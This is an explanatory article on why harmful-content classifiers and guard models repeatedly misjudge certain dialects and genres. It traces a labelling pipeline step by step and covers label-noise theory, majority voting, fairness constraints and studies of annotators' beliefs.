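# Systematic error in harmful-content classifiers: how biased labels and training texts lead to the misjudging of particular kinds of writing

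## How a harmful-content classifier gets its labels

A harm classifier is a computer model that scores a text for a harmful property, such as toxicity, hate speech or propaganda. Social networks and news sites use these models to decide which comments to hide or send to a human moderator, and AI companies use them to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. Most are trained on texts that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. If those labels are biased or the texts are unrepresentative, the classifier tends to repeatedly misjudge the same kinds of writing, such as a dialect, a community's slang or a political genre.

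In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several small open language models as moderators on a harmless sentence that begins "coming out to my parents was the hardest thing i ever had to do" and then calls it the most freeing thing as well. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged the sentence, and Gemma-2-9B did not.

One sentence can't show that the first two models are biased against gay people. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of all the harmless items in Hu's test, whatever their subject, so it is unsurprising that it flagged this one. Showing bias would require a comparison, such as whether the model flags harmless sentences about coming out more often than harmless sentences about moving house. Hu did not break the errors down by group, so the test doesn't show whether the models have this bias.

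A classifier's errors are systematic when they recur in one direction for an identifiable kind of text. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate speech classifiers over 681,995 comments from five YouTube chess channels and read 1,000 of the comments that at least one classifier had flagged. Of these, 82.4% were not hate speech; a typical example is "White's attack on Black is brutal". The misclassified comments share a vocabulary (black, white, attack, threat), which random errors would not. The place to look for the origin of such errors is the process that produced the labels.

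### One tweet, six steps

One of the two classifiers in the chess test came from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017), which describes each stage of building the classifier and quotes some of the tweets it misclassified. In one, a film fan wrote, "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor" in the lead role of a major film. This section follows that tweet through the whole process.

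The team first searched Twitter for words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech, using a list compiled by the website Hatebase. They then downloaded the full timelines of the 33,458 users this turned up, 85.4 million tweets in all, and drew a random sample of 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. The film fan's tweet was presumably included because of "gay" or "queer". A keyword search of this kind can collect identity words mostly from posts that use them as insults. This is a form of sampling bias, and collecting more tweets the same way does not correct it.

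Next, someone has to write guidelines telling the annotators (the people who assign the labels) what to look for. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or that aims to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. They offered three labels: hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They also warned that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. Guidelines can go wrong by combining two different harms under one label. For example, the instructions for *HQP* (2023), a dataset of tweets for detecting propaganda, counted hate against Muslims as propaganda.

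Paid crowd workers then labelled the tweets. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech models that reused the data, reports that 92% of the tweets had exactly three annotators and the rest had between four and nine. The annotators correctly labelled the film fan's tweet "neither", but they labelled as hate speech a tweet that protested against a slur by asking why nobody was boycotting the "racist 'redskins'". Davidson and colleagues suspect that they skimmed. When many annotators share a habit like that, their mistakes on one kind of text are all in the same direction, which results in annotator bias.

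The fourth step combines several opinions into one gold label, which is treated as correct from then on. Here each tweet got the label that most of its annotators chose, and tweets without a majority were dropped, which left 24,802. Only 5% of the tweets were hate speech by majority vote and only 1.3% unanimously, so about three quarters of the hate labels rest on a split vote. After aggregation, a two-to-one label is identical to a three-to-nothing label, and the dissenting opinion is lost. This discards a lot of information if annotators usually disagree, and *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of comments.

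Training is the fifth. Davidson and colleagues turned each tweet into a list of numbers, such as weighted counts of its words and short phrases, its readability and its sentiment, and fitted a logistic regression for each of the three labels. The predicted probability of a label is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is one of the numbers, each w is a weight, b is a constant, and training adjusts the weights until p fits the gold labels as closely as it can. A word that turns up mostly in tweets with a "hate speech" label tends to get a positive weight for that label, and from then on it raises the score of any text that contains it, friendly or not. Such a word is a false cue. This is probably what happened to the film fan: the annotators had got the tweet right, and the classifier still put it among the hateful or offensive ones. (The fan also wrote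 "damn", which may not have helped.)

The last step is applying the classifier to new text. Davidson and colleagues gave each tweet the label with the highest probability, but many working systems return a single score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a text is flagged. In Talk, a commenting tool for websites, the default threshold was 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scored above it, the commenter got a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the new version still scored too high, it went to a moderator instead of appearing on the page. A threshold that suits most writers can be too low for one group, whose harmless comments then repeatedly go to moderators.

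### Toxicity, hate speech and propaganda

The word "harmful" covers several properties that come apart quite easily, and a classifier for one is a poor guide to another.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives the most familiar definition of toxicity, a comment that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition is largely about manners. The comment "you idiot, that is far too much salt" under a recipe counts as toxic, even though it attacks no group and promotes no cause.

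The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. Insulting a government or a religious doctrine does not count. According to the same page, international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, so every dataset builder has to write one. Hate speech can also be polite. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites a sentence from the test collection ToxiGen which asserts, in dry statistical language, that people's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin. It contains no slur or rude word. Some researchers treat all hate speech as toxic by definition and would call this sentence toxic, but a classifier that has learned to spot rudeness has little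 basis for flagging it.

Propaganda is defined by its purpose. The standard definition dates from 1938, and *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) takes two elements from it: an attempt to influence opinion, and the intention to do so. The claims may be true or false, and the aim may be harmful, harmless or even good. "Our great leader is the epitome of wisdom", an example in *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (2025), is propaganda but is neither toxic nor hateful. Someone who shouts a slur at a neighbour is being hateful but is not trying to persuade anyone. Intention is hard to judge from text alone, and some researchers have given every article the label of the outlet that published it (a source-level label) instead of annotating each article.

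### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier can flag a harmless text or miss a harmful one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag. Overall accuracy mixes the two, and the mixture can hide a great deal. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, with these invented results:

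| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 800 | 800 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Harmful posts | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful posts not flagged | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

The classifier makes 100 mistakes in each dialect, so it looks fair to anyone who checks only accuracy. But it flags harmless posts four times as often in dialect A as in dialect B. This is over-flagging, a higher false positive rate for one group or genre than for others. The classifier also misses abuse four times as often in dialect B as in dialect A. This is under-detection, a higher false negative rate for harm in one language or form, or against one group, than for other harm. Over-flagging mainly hurts writers, while under-detection mainly hurts the people the abuse is aimed at.

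If π is the share of posts that are harmful, then

accuracy = 1 − [(1 − π) × false positive rate + π × false negative rate]

and when π is small, as on most ordinary platforms, the false negative rate barely matters to the total. Hu's results show how far this can go. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful items but flagged only about 10% of the harmless ones. Hu's cost calculation nevertheless made it the preferred model where harmful content is 5% of the stream or less, unless the operator counts a miss as much worse than a false alarm. In the original study of the film fan's tweet, too, overall precision and recall were about 0.9, while the classifier misfiled almost 40% of the hate speech.

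In the chess study, 82.4% is the share of *flagged* comments that were harmless, not the false positive rate. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues flagged 1.25% of the chess comments, and in a hand-checked sample 87% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged only about 1.1% of all the comments. Showing that it over-flags chess talk would require the rate for harmless comments about other subjects, such as football or cooking, which Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh did not measure. They do provide good evidence about which words lead the classifiers to flag a comment.

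### Three kinds of system

Researchers have tested three sorts of classifier, and the labels enter each of them a little differently.

The oldest kind of classifier is a model trained on a particular set of labelled posts, like the set described above. Outsiders can often download both the posts and the model, so they can trace a mistake to the labels.

That is much harder with commercial scoring services, because a customer sends in a text and gets back only a score. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all offered one. The best known is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It covers 18 languages and returns a number between 0 and 1 for toxicity and for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. It scores each text without the conversation around it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports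 a peak of 500 million requests a day and lists the New York Times among the users. It also identifies 241 papers that use or study the service, but argues that Perspective was never fit to be a research standard. The service closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Because researchers will no longer be able to rerun old experiments on the live service, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text.

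The newest classifiers are guard models, which are language models adapted to judge whether a text breaks a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from what the flagged examples have in common, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard is given both the policy and the text and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. An operator can therefore change the rules without collecting new labels.

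This approach only partly solves the labelling problem. OpenAI modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on an internal tool that it had trained with rewards for matching human experts' judgments, so people's labels still shaped how the tool applies a policy. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. False alarms and missed harmful content both remain. Hu found that four older open guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

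Language models that are given examples of what to flag can flag far too many posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of the same posts when given one kind of example and 55.1% when given another. Gemini 3.5, a newer and stronger model, stayed below 6% throughout.

In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) present an NVIDIA guard model that accepts a custom policy and was trained partly on labels from in-house annotators. They warn that these labels can reflect the annotators' cultural background, their reading of the policy and their fatigue. They write that these influences, together with a narrow choice of training images, can make the model block too much from some communities and miss harm in less represented dialects and languages. They advise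 anyone who deploys the model to test it on their own users first.

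## Random and systematic error in labels

NVIDIA's warning lists both fatigue and cultural background, which damage a dataset in different ways. A tired annotator makes mistakes on all kinds of posts, labeling some harmful posts harmless and some harmless posts harmful. An annotator who doesn't know a community's slang makes the same mistake whenever that slang turns up. Researchers call any wrong label "noise." A classifier can recover from a surprising amount of noise if the mistakes run equally in both directions, but more labels from the same annotators won't help if the mistakes run mostly in one direction.

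### Four kinds of label noise

| Kind of noise | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Nothing | Annotators click the wrong button on 5% of posts |
| Class-dependent | The correct label | Annotators miss 20% of hate speech but mislabel only 2% of harmless posts |
| Instance-dependent | The text itself | Annotators misread sarcasm more often than plain statements |
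| Group-dependent | The correct label and the group the text belongs to | Annotators often take harmless satire for abuse, but read news comments well |

Group-dependent noise is a simple case of instance-dependent noise, in which a text's group, such as its dialect or genre, is the only thing about its wording that affects how likely it is to be mislabeled. All four definitions assume that each post has a correct label, which some researchers dispute.

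"Instance-dependent" has two meanings. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, use the term only for noise that, on any given text, is as likely to turn "harmful" into "harmless" as the reverse. Others let the two rates differ. The theorems further down depend on which meaning is used.

### Where the learned boundary falls

A classifier works from the wording alone, and at that level many posts look alike. Take a set of lookalike posts and let p be the share of them that really are harmful. Let a be the rate at which annotators label harmless posts harmful, and b the rate at which they label harmful posts harmless. A "harmful" label can then come about in two ways. Either the post is harmful and the annotator got it right, which has probability (1 − b)p, or the post is harmless and the annotator got it wrong, which has probability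 a(1 − p). So the share of these posts with a "harmful" label is

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p)

A classifier trained on enough of these labels learns q. It never has access to p. If it flags posts whenever q is above one half, some rearranging shows which posts it really flags, namely those with

p > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

as long as a + b is less than 1. (At exactly 1 the labels contain no information, and above 1 they are back to front.)

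Suppose, with invented numbers, that annotators mistake 5% of harmless news comments for abuse and miss 5% of harmful ones, so a = b = 0.05. The cut-off is then 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, the same as with perfect labels. Suppose they also mistake 45% of harmless satirical posts for abuse and miss 5% of harmful ones, so a = 0.45 and b = 0.05. The cut-off for satire then falls to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

| True probability of harm (p) | News comments labelled harmful (q) | Satire labelled harmful (q) |
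|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 55% |
| 70% | 68% | 80% |

In the middle row, four out of five satirical posts of this kind are harmless, but the classifier flags them all, although it would pass news comments that carry the same risk. If annotators misread more than half of all harmless satire, the cut-off drops below zero and the classifier flags every satirical post. The opposite skew makes the classifier miss harmful posts. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.45, a post needs a 90% chance of being harmful before the classifier flags it.

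More data doesn't correct this error. Suppose the training set contains 100 satirical posts from the middle row. On average, 55 of them are labeled "harmful", but in about one sample in seven, fewer than half are, and the classifier gets these posts right by chance. With 1,000 such posts, this happens in fewer than one sample in a thousand. In a larger dataset, the share of "harmful" labels is more likely to be close to 55%, so the classifier is more likely to learn the wrong label.

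This assumes that the classifier can tell satire from news comments. If it can't, and the two are equally common and otherwise alike, it learns from the average of their error rates and applies a cut-off of about 0.36 to both. It then judges satire more accurately and news comments less accurately. But vocabulary and grammar usually reveal a dialect or genre, so a text classifier seems more likely to learn a separate cut-off for each.

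Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the effect of biased labels on census, crime, credit and medical data, but not on text. They switched some members of a disadvantaged group from the favourable label to the unfavourable one, which is equivalent to labelling harmless posts harmful. In one dataset, the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000. The model correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, and mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened this gap from 8 to 21 percentage points. Removing every woman from the training data also produced a gap of 21 points.

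Ceccon and colleagues made eight comparisons of this kind. When a fifth of the favourable labels were switched, six of the eight showed a larger average gap with the group included than with it left out. Only one of those six differences was larger than its own standard deviation, so it is safer to say that including the group was no better than leaving it out than to say it was worse. The damage was greatest where other features revealed the group almost perfectly. In the two datasets where they revealed it least, the effect was not statistically significant even when every favourable label was switched.

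### What the theorems guarantee

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that with K possible labels, symmetric noise does no damage in the limit of unlimited data if it affects less than (K − 1)/K of the labels. This threshold is half for a choice between harmful and harmless, and two thirds for the three labels in the tweet dataset of Davidson and colleagues. At the threshold, every label is equally likely, whatever the text. Below it, the most probable label stays the most probable despite the noise, so a classifier that learns the noisy probabilities accurately still makes the best possible decision.

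In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy stayed above 90%, but networks needed more correctly labelled data as the noise increased. To reach 90%, a network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled examples with ten noisy labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. When the researchers skewed the wrong labels towards one particular wrong digit, performance held up until that digit was nearly as common a label as the right one.

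Noise doesn't have to be equally common on every text, either. Menon and colleagues prove that the best decision stays the same if the chance of a flip varies from text to text, provided that on each text it is equal in both directions and below one half. Calling that chance f and setting a = b = f in the formula above gives

q − 0.5 = (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5)

The noise moves q closer to one half but never past it. Even if annotators misread sarcasm 40% of the time and plain statements 2% of the time, the ideal classifier would flag the same posts as it would without the noise.

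Menon and colleagues also show that the result holds only for a threshold of 0.5, but real moderation systems can use a different one. The commenting tool Talk had a default of 0.8. If annotators mislabel 30% of the abusive texts and 30% of the harmless texts of some kind, q for that kind of text can only lie between 0.3 and 0.7. A classifier whose scores match q would then never flag such a text at 0.8, no matter how abusive it was. Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions can therefore cause under-detection too, if they are more common on one kind of text than on others.

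At a cut-off of 0.5, however, one-directional error is what does the damage. The boundary formula can be rewritten as

cut-off = 0.5 − (a − b) / (2(1 − a − b))

and the shift disappears when a equals b. Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 result by Lugosi on how bad the shift can get, which says that the error can grow by a factor of 1 + 2|a − b| / (1 − 2 max(a, b)). For the satire example that is a factor of nine. It applies to posts just above the new boundary, which are harmful 10% of the time: flagging them is wrong 90% of the time, and leaving them alone would be wrong 10% of the time.

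A team that knew a and b could undo the shift by raising the threshold for satire from 0.5 to 0.7, since q is 0.7 when p is 0.5. But a and b can be hard to estimate. If they depend only on the correct label, researchers can estimate them from anchor points, which are texts whose correct label is certain. For noise that also depends on the text, Im and Grigas (2023) prove in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that for any method and any number of noisy labels, there are cases in which the expected error exceeds the best possible error by at least ρ/16, where ρ is the upper limit on a + b.

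Their proof uses two imaginary worlds, each with three kinds of post: certainly harmful, certainly harmless, and in between. In the first world, two thirds of the in-between posts are harmful, and annotators miss a quarter of those. In the second, only one third are harmful, and annotators wrongly label a quarter of the harmless ones harmful. In both worlds, annotators therefore label exactly half of the in-between posts harmful. The right decision is to flag these posts in the first world and pass them in the second, but the datasets are identical, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

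Im and Grigas conclude that learning from such labels is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions. Their conclusion is about the worst case. Many datasets may be fine, but one can't tell which from the labels alone.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, locate the error more precisely, and for any number of classes, in the region where the best decision under the noisy labels differs from the best decision under the correct ones. For satire, this region contains every post with p between 0.1 and 0.5. Outside it, the error shrinks as data accumulate, though slowly near the boundary. At p = 0.05, the labels of satirical posts favor the correct decision, but by Zhu and colleagues' measure their signal is about a sixteenth as strong as for news comments. Zhu and colleagues also prove that ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy for someone who has only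 noisy labels, which fits what Im and Grigas found for two classes.

### What voting does

The justification for majority labels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists what the original theorem requires: a choice between two options, and voters who are equally competent, independent, and more likely to be right than wrong. The last condition fails when most annotators misread a genre, and adding annotators then makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

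Suppose that 60% of the people in an annotator pool take harmless satire for abuse, and that a team draws annotators from the pool at random for each post. The chance that at least three of five get it wrong is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

| Annotators per post | Majority wrong if 60% misread the genre | Majority wrong if 40% misread it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
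| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

If 40% of annotators misread one genre and 60% misread another, a majority vote of 25 annotators reduces errors in the first but increases them in the second. The gap between the genres' error rates grows from 20 percentage points with single annotators to about 70 in the gold labels, at 25 times the labelling budget. In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) call majority voting in small crowds "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". They derive an upper bound on this effect that grows with the square root of the number of annotators when the annotators share a bias.

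They also work out when adding annotators does help. If every competent annotator is right at least 75% of the time, more than two thirds of the pool must be competent to guarantee that the majority vote converges on the correct label, since the guarantee has to hold even if everyone else is always wrong. If the competent annotators are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, nearly the whole pool must be competent. Weighting each annotator's vote would work better than simple majority voting, and could even reverse the votes of people who are usually wrong about satire. But calculating the ideal weights requires gold-standard labels, which the team didn't have.

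Majority voting leaves some label errors in place even when the pool of annotators is reliable on average. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as voters are added, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases that the average voter gets wrong more often than right. If 5% of posts belong to a genre that most of the pool misreads, about 5% of the gold labels will stay wrong, all of them in that genre.

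Milder forms of shared error also make extra votes less valuable. According to *Odds Law*, n correlated voters are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, where γ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten. Language models' errors may be more correlated than people's, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was worth two independent votes.

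### Can fairness constraints repair the damage?

If the labels can't be trusted for one group, a team might add a fairness constraint, a training rule that forces some rate to be equal across groups. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove that the right constraint can recover the best possible classifier from biased labels. They recommend a constraint called equal opportunity. They write about loans and college admissions, where the "positive" label is the favourable one. In moderation the favourable label is "harmless", so for a harm classifier equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

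A training algorithm can check the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags only against the labels it has, but this check can work even when the labels are biased. Take 1,000 news comments and 1,000 satirical posts, with 800 harmless and 200 harmful in each genre. Suppose a good classifier flags 10% of harmless posts and 90% of harmful ones in both genres. The annotators label all the news comments correctly but call 360 of the harmless satirical posts harmful. The 440 satirical posts still labeled "harmless" really are harmless, and the classifier flags about 44 of them, or 10%. The measured rate is still correct, so the good classifier passes the check. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that this holds generally for the kind of bias that Blum and Stangl study.

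The constraint also rules out the easy way to fit biased labels, which is to flag all satire. A classifier that did so would have to flag all news comments too, and would pay for it with a large error on labels that are mostly right. Let r be satire's share of the data, η the error rate of the best possible classifier, and ν the share of harmless satire that annotators mislabel. If label bias is the only problem, Blum and Stangl show that the method works when

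(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0

If satire makes up at most a quarter of the data, and the best classifier is wrong less than a third of the time, this is true for any ν below 100%. Sharma and Deshpande later proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

The theorem also assumes that only one group's harmless posts are mislabelled, and that this happens at random. The classifier must have unlimited data and be allowed to use a separate rule for each group. Both groups must also contain the same proportion of harmful posts, which is probably the hardest assumption to defend for real dialects and genres. Blum and Stangl admit that it may be unrealistic in some settings.

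If annotators instead label all the harmless satire correctly but miss 80 of the 200 harmful satirical posts, 880 posts are labeled harmless, 80 of which are abusive. The same good classifier flags 80 of the 800 truly harmless posts and 72 of the 80 abusive ones. That is 17% of the satire labeled harmless, against 10% for news comments, so the classifier appears to over-flag satire even though it flags only 10% of the truly harmless posts. To satisfy the constraint, training has to make the classifier flag less satire or more news comments. Flagging less satire would let through more abuse in the genre where annotators were already missing it.

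Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, prove a more drastic version. They take two identical groups, one with correct labels and one with symmetric noise, and require equal true positive rates on the labels as given. Only classifiers that flag harmful and harmless posts at the same rate meet this requirement, and such classifiers are useless. The fairness requirement causes the whole problem, because without it, symmetric noise below one half would do no harm in the limit of unlimited data.

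They then tested it on the census income data. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's labels unchanged, and trained one classifier with the constraint and one without. The constraint lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men. It also raised the men's false positive rate from 47% to 84%.

The two results differ mainly in whether the constraint is measured on posts with wrong labels. Blum and Stangl constrain a rate measured on posts labelled harmless, and under their assumptions no harmful post receives that label. Wang and colleagues constrain a rate measured on a set that includes mislabelled posts. In one of their examples, the errors go one way and affect a single group, just as Blum and Stangl assume, but the constraint still backfires because the errors fall in the set it uses. For the same reason, Blum and Stangl find that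 one-way label bias causes equalized odds to fail, since this stricter constraint compares the groups on posts labelled harmful as well as those labelled harmless. The other difference is that Wang and colleagues' impossibility proof assumes a single rule for both groups, whereas Blum and Stangl allow separate ones.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for the unfairness that remains hidden when a classifier satisfies equalized odds on noisy labels. The formula multiplies the difference between the two groups' flip rates by the difference between the classifier's measured true and false positive rates. I am less confident in the exact size it gives than in the warning that unfairness can remain hidden, because the derivation assumes that the classifier's decision gives no further information about the true label once the noisy label is known.

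 Any useful classifier breaks that assumption, since the wording of a post holds information about the truth that a noisy label has lost.

Demographic parity, a constraint that ignores labels, requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts in each group. Singer and colleagues use it to adjust crowd-sourced labels after voting, partly because it can be checked without knowing the correct labels. But if one genre contains more abuse than another, a classifier that flags equal shares must either over-flag the second or miss abuse in the first.

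Wang and colleagues propose estimating each group's error rates and building them into both the training objective and the constraint. In their experiments, this improved both accuracy and fairness. Other researchers try to correct the labels instead. *GFLC* (2025) takes this approach, and it describes an earlier method by Tjandra and Wiens that learns the pattern of mistakes from an "alignment set", a small subset of the data whose correct labels are known.

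## Annotators' beliefs and the idea of a correct label

An alignment set works only if somebody knows its posts' correct labels. It is easier to imagine somebody knowing the correct label for a comment about chess than for this post from the social network Gab, which Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran discuss in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021): "They should force the 'refugees' to wear this crap." Two thirds of the post's annotators called it hate speech and the rest did not. The dissenters may have been careless, may not have known what "this crap" referred to, or may have understood the post and thought it nasty but not hateful.

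### Carelessness, missing context and values

Carelessness is the only one of these causes of disagreement that resembles random noise, which extra votes tend to cancel out. Even careless errors aren't always random, since annotators can share a careless habit, as those who labelled the "racist 'redskins'" tweet probably did.

Adding more annotators doesn't help when context is missing, because it is usually missing for all of them. An annotator who sees "White's attack on Black is brutal" without knowing that it comes from a chess channel may flag it, and so may the next four. Telling them the source would help. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which annotators judged tweets differently once they knew the writer's probable race or dialect.

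The wording of the question also affects labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label 2,000 forum comments, with 20 workers per comment in each of two conditions. Some workers answered only whether a comment had certain features, such as obscene language. Others saw a forum rule against those features and answered whether the comment broke it. Logically, the answers should match. But workers who weren't shown the rule reported the features more often than the others reported violations, and a classifier trained on the feature answers had a higher false positive rate. For comments the gap was small, less than eight percentage points on average. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging somebody's conduct.

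Annotators who read carefully and know the context can still disagree because their values differ, and neither more votes nor more information will settle these disagreements. The usual quality checks treat annotators who often disagree with the others as unreliable, so a team can mistake good annotators with different values for bad ones. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority with its own opinion on some posts. Estimates from a standard tool that infers reliability from agreement correlated at 0.58 with the annotators' true reliability, compared with 0.81 for a method that allowed each group its own correct answer.

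### How strongly beliefs predict ratings

The best-known evidence that values affect labels comes from Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were vulgar but harmless, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Five were in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans and some other people use. The last five were anti-Black but contained no swearing, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The participants were 85% white and 13% Black, and 59% liberal and 29% conservative.

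The participants then filled in questionnaires that measured seven attitudes. The "racist beliefs" scale, for example, measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and "language purism" is the belief that there is one correct way to use English. These are the correlations with the ratings, where a dash means that Sap and colleagues reported no significant link:

| Annotator's attitude | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Vulgar posts rated offensive |
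|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | 0.44 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Language purism | −0.17 | – | 0.11 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (just short of significant) | 0.17 |

Annotators' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation (the squared correlation) in how racist they found the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. So the study is strong evidence that annotators' beliefs can lead to under-detection of racism, and much weaker evidence that they cause over-flagging of AAE. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts, which Sap and colleagues had not expected.

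The link between annotators' scores on the racist beliefs scale and their ratings of anti-Black posts may be partly circular. One of the five posts asserts that "Anti-Black racism isn't that big of a deal", which is close to what the scale measures, and people rarely call a statement racist if they agree with it. But this hardly matters to a team hiring annotators, because if the annotators agree with such posts, the classifier will learn to let those posts through.

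A second study was closer to ordinary labelling, with 173 annotators rating 571 posts and six ratings per post. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberals did. But these posts could also contain swearwords and slurs, so some of the difference may be a response to vulgarity rather than dialect. Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings from annotators who held more racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings from annotators who held fewer. The difference between the two correlations narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot.

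Few datasets include the information needed to repeat this analysis. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half of the datasets it covered report nothing about who the annotators were, and only three report their political leanings.

### Who gets outvoted

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, estimated how such differences would affect readers of a moderated site. They reused the ratings from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, in which 16,221 Americans scored the toxicity of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and decided whether each should stay up. About five people rated each comment.

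When groups judged the same comments, the estimated chance that a woman would want a comment removed was 33%, against 30% for a man. The chance was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. It was 33% for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 31% for everyone else. Women and Asian respondents had a lower bar for removal, but did not find the comments more toxic than other people did.

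Chen and Lee then simulated moderation. Each run drew a team of 20 respondents with a chosen demographic mix. For every comment that at least one team member had rated, one such member's real answer decided whether it was removed. Chen and Lee used each group's own ratings to calculate the share of toxicity removed for that group, averaged over 2,000 runs. As men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the share of toxicity removed for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

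A team that mirrors the population doesn't fix this for everyone. Chen and Lee tried four realistic teams, including one that matched the US population and one that matched Reddit's moderators on gender, age and education. Black respondents got a reduction of 10.6% to 13.5%, the smallest of any racial group with all four teams. LGB respondents got 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else, and caught up only when LGB people made up more than about 40% of the team. That threshold rose to roughly 70% when a majority of five moderators decided, as one would expect, since majority voting magnifies the more common opinion.

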